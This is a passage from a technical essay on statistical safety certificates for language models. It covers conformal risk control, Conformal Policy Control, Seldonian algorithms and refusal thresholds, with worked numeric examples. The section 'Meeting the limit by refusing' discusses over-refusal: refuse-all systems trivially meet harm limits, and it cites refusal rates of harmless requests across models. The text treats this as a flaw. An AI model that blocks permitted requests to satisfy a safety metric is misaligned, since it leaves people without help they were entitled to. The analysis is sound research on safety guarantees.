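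Wang and colleagues state that the combined limit holds with probability at least 95% over the calibration data. This claim is too strong, because the second stage controls its risk only on average. Their results also suggest this. If the reported spreads are standard deviations and the miss rates are roughly normal, the miss rate exceeded 14.5% in 9% to 31% of trials, depending on the model, though some of this is noise in the test.

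SAFER's guarantee also doesn't cover harmful answers. It ensures that a set usually contains a correct answer, but the other answers can be false or dangerous, and each extra sample is another chance to include one. A safety version would have to limit how often the set contains any harmful answer.

### Limiting departure from a trusted model

Conformal Policy Control, introduced earlier as a way to reuse logged data, can also work as a layer around a finished model. Let r be the new model's probability of giving an answer divided by the trusted model's, and let c be an adjustable cap on that ratio. At deployment, the new model generates an answer, and the system shows it if r is at most c. If r is higher, the system shows the answer with probability c/r and otherwise discards it and tries again. With c = 2, for instance, an answer that the new model gives six times as often as the trusted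 one has a one in three chance of being shown each time it is generated.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task that imitates the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences, some of which broke the rules of the task. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80%. The cap kept it near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results are useful for design, but results at a limit of 60% are weak evidence of how the method would perform at the low rates that safety requires.

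A related method needs no trusted model. It removes claims with low confidence scores and limits the share of the remaining claims that are false. In tests on medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, over 25 random splits, it kept the average share of false claims within each limit. It also retained more true claims than Learn then Test, partly because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average.

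Using the cap on long answers can take a lot of computation. If answers are 500 tokens long and the divergence per token is 0.05, the small difference in the earlier example, a system with a cap of 10 would have to generate about 30 answers for each one it shows. The trusted model must also have some chance of giving every answer the new model might give, so a model that always refuses can't serve as the trusted model, however safe it is.

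### Can a Seldonian algorithm regulate someone else's model?

Prinster and colleagues say their method, Conformal Policy Control, differs most from Seldonian algorithms in how it handles an unsafe model. In their view, a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that a third party has already trained. Conformal Policy Control can make such a model safe to deploy by moving its behaviour closer to that of a trusted model.

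A safety test alone can certify any fixed model, whoever trained it, but if the model breaks a 10% limit on 12% of prompts, the test can only reject it. Seldonian algorithms in general can do more. Their definition covers any procedure that returns an unsafe solution with probability at most δ, and the solution can be a third party's network with a refusal threshold around it. The parameter θ is then the threshold, and Learn then Test is a Seldonian algorithm for choosing it. Thomas and colleagues had already regulated a finished policy in 2015 by mixing an old policy with a new one. Training only the last layer under a constraint applies the same idea to a few hundred parameters instead of one.

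A filter needs only the text of an answer, so it can regulate some models that Conformal Policy Control can't. Conformal Policy Control's cap requires the probabilities that the trusted model and the new model each assign to an answer, and some commercial models don't provide them. The advantage of Conformal Policy Control is that it can calibrate the cap on the trusted model's records, without first trying out the new model. But this requires good evidence that the trusted model is safe.

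### Meeting the limit by refusing

A system that refuses every prompt satisfies any limit on the share of all prompts that get a harmful response. Conformal risk control relies on such a fallback, and *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that the most conservative action always meets the target. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether the system is useful.

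How much a system has to refuse depends on the quality of its risk score. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 passes with 50 refusals in 1,000. If the score contained no information about harm, the system would have to refuse about 300 prompts to reduce the number of harmful answers to 84. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 language models and finds almost no correlation between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% and complied with 11.7%. Frequent refusals are therefore poor evidence of safety, though a comparison between models doesn't show what happens when one model's filter becomes stricter.

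One remedy is to limit the harmful share of the answers shown, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do for the errors of an image classifier that may abstain. At a threshold of 0.8, the system shows 950 answers, of which 82 are harmful. The p-value rises from 0.030 to 0.086, so this threshold now fails and the developer has to use 0.6. If the score were uninformative, the harmful share would stay at 12% however often the system refused, so no threshold would be safe.

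Another remedy is to add a second constraint, such as withholding at most 5% of harmless answers. Learn then Test would then accept a threshold only if it passes both tests, which it checks by using the larger of the two p-values. With the original measure of harm, only 0.8 can pass, because 0.6 already withholds 8% of harmless answers. Testing can no longer start with the strictest threshold, 0.2, because it fails the new test, so the developer has to use separate data to find a better starting point.

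### When should training do better?

Searching over a few settings largely avoids the problem of a network memorising its candidate data, because the network never trains on the calibration data. The calibration data must still be independent of the network, the risk score and the list of settings, and adding new thresholds after a failure counts as a retry. Testing for rare harms also still requires just as much data.

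Training under the constraint should work better than a filter when harm is common, because it can replace a bad answer with a good one instead of only withholding it. In Safe RLHF, even a perfect filter around the original model would have had to withhold answers to about half of all prompts to match the trained model's low rate of harmful answers. However, some of the trained model's harmless answers may also be refusals.

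Training is also the better choice when no score can separate harmful answers from harmless ones. This can easily happen if the developer filters with the same cost model used in training, since it tends to miss the harmful answers that remain. Refusals can also be harmful, for instance when someone needs urgent medical advice. In facial recognition, a filter could equalise accuracy for men and women by refusing to classify the more difficult photos of women, but women would then get worse service because more of their photos would be refused.

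A filter is more attractive than constrained training when harmful answers are rare and easy to recognise, or when the developer can't change the weights. A developer who can change them can also combine the two methods by training under the constraint first, then choosing a refusal threshold on fresh data. Only the final system needs a certificate, so the developer can use all of δ when choosing the threshold.
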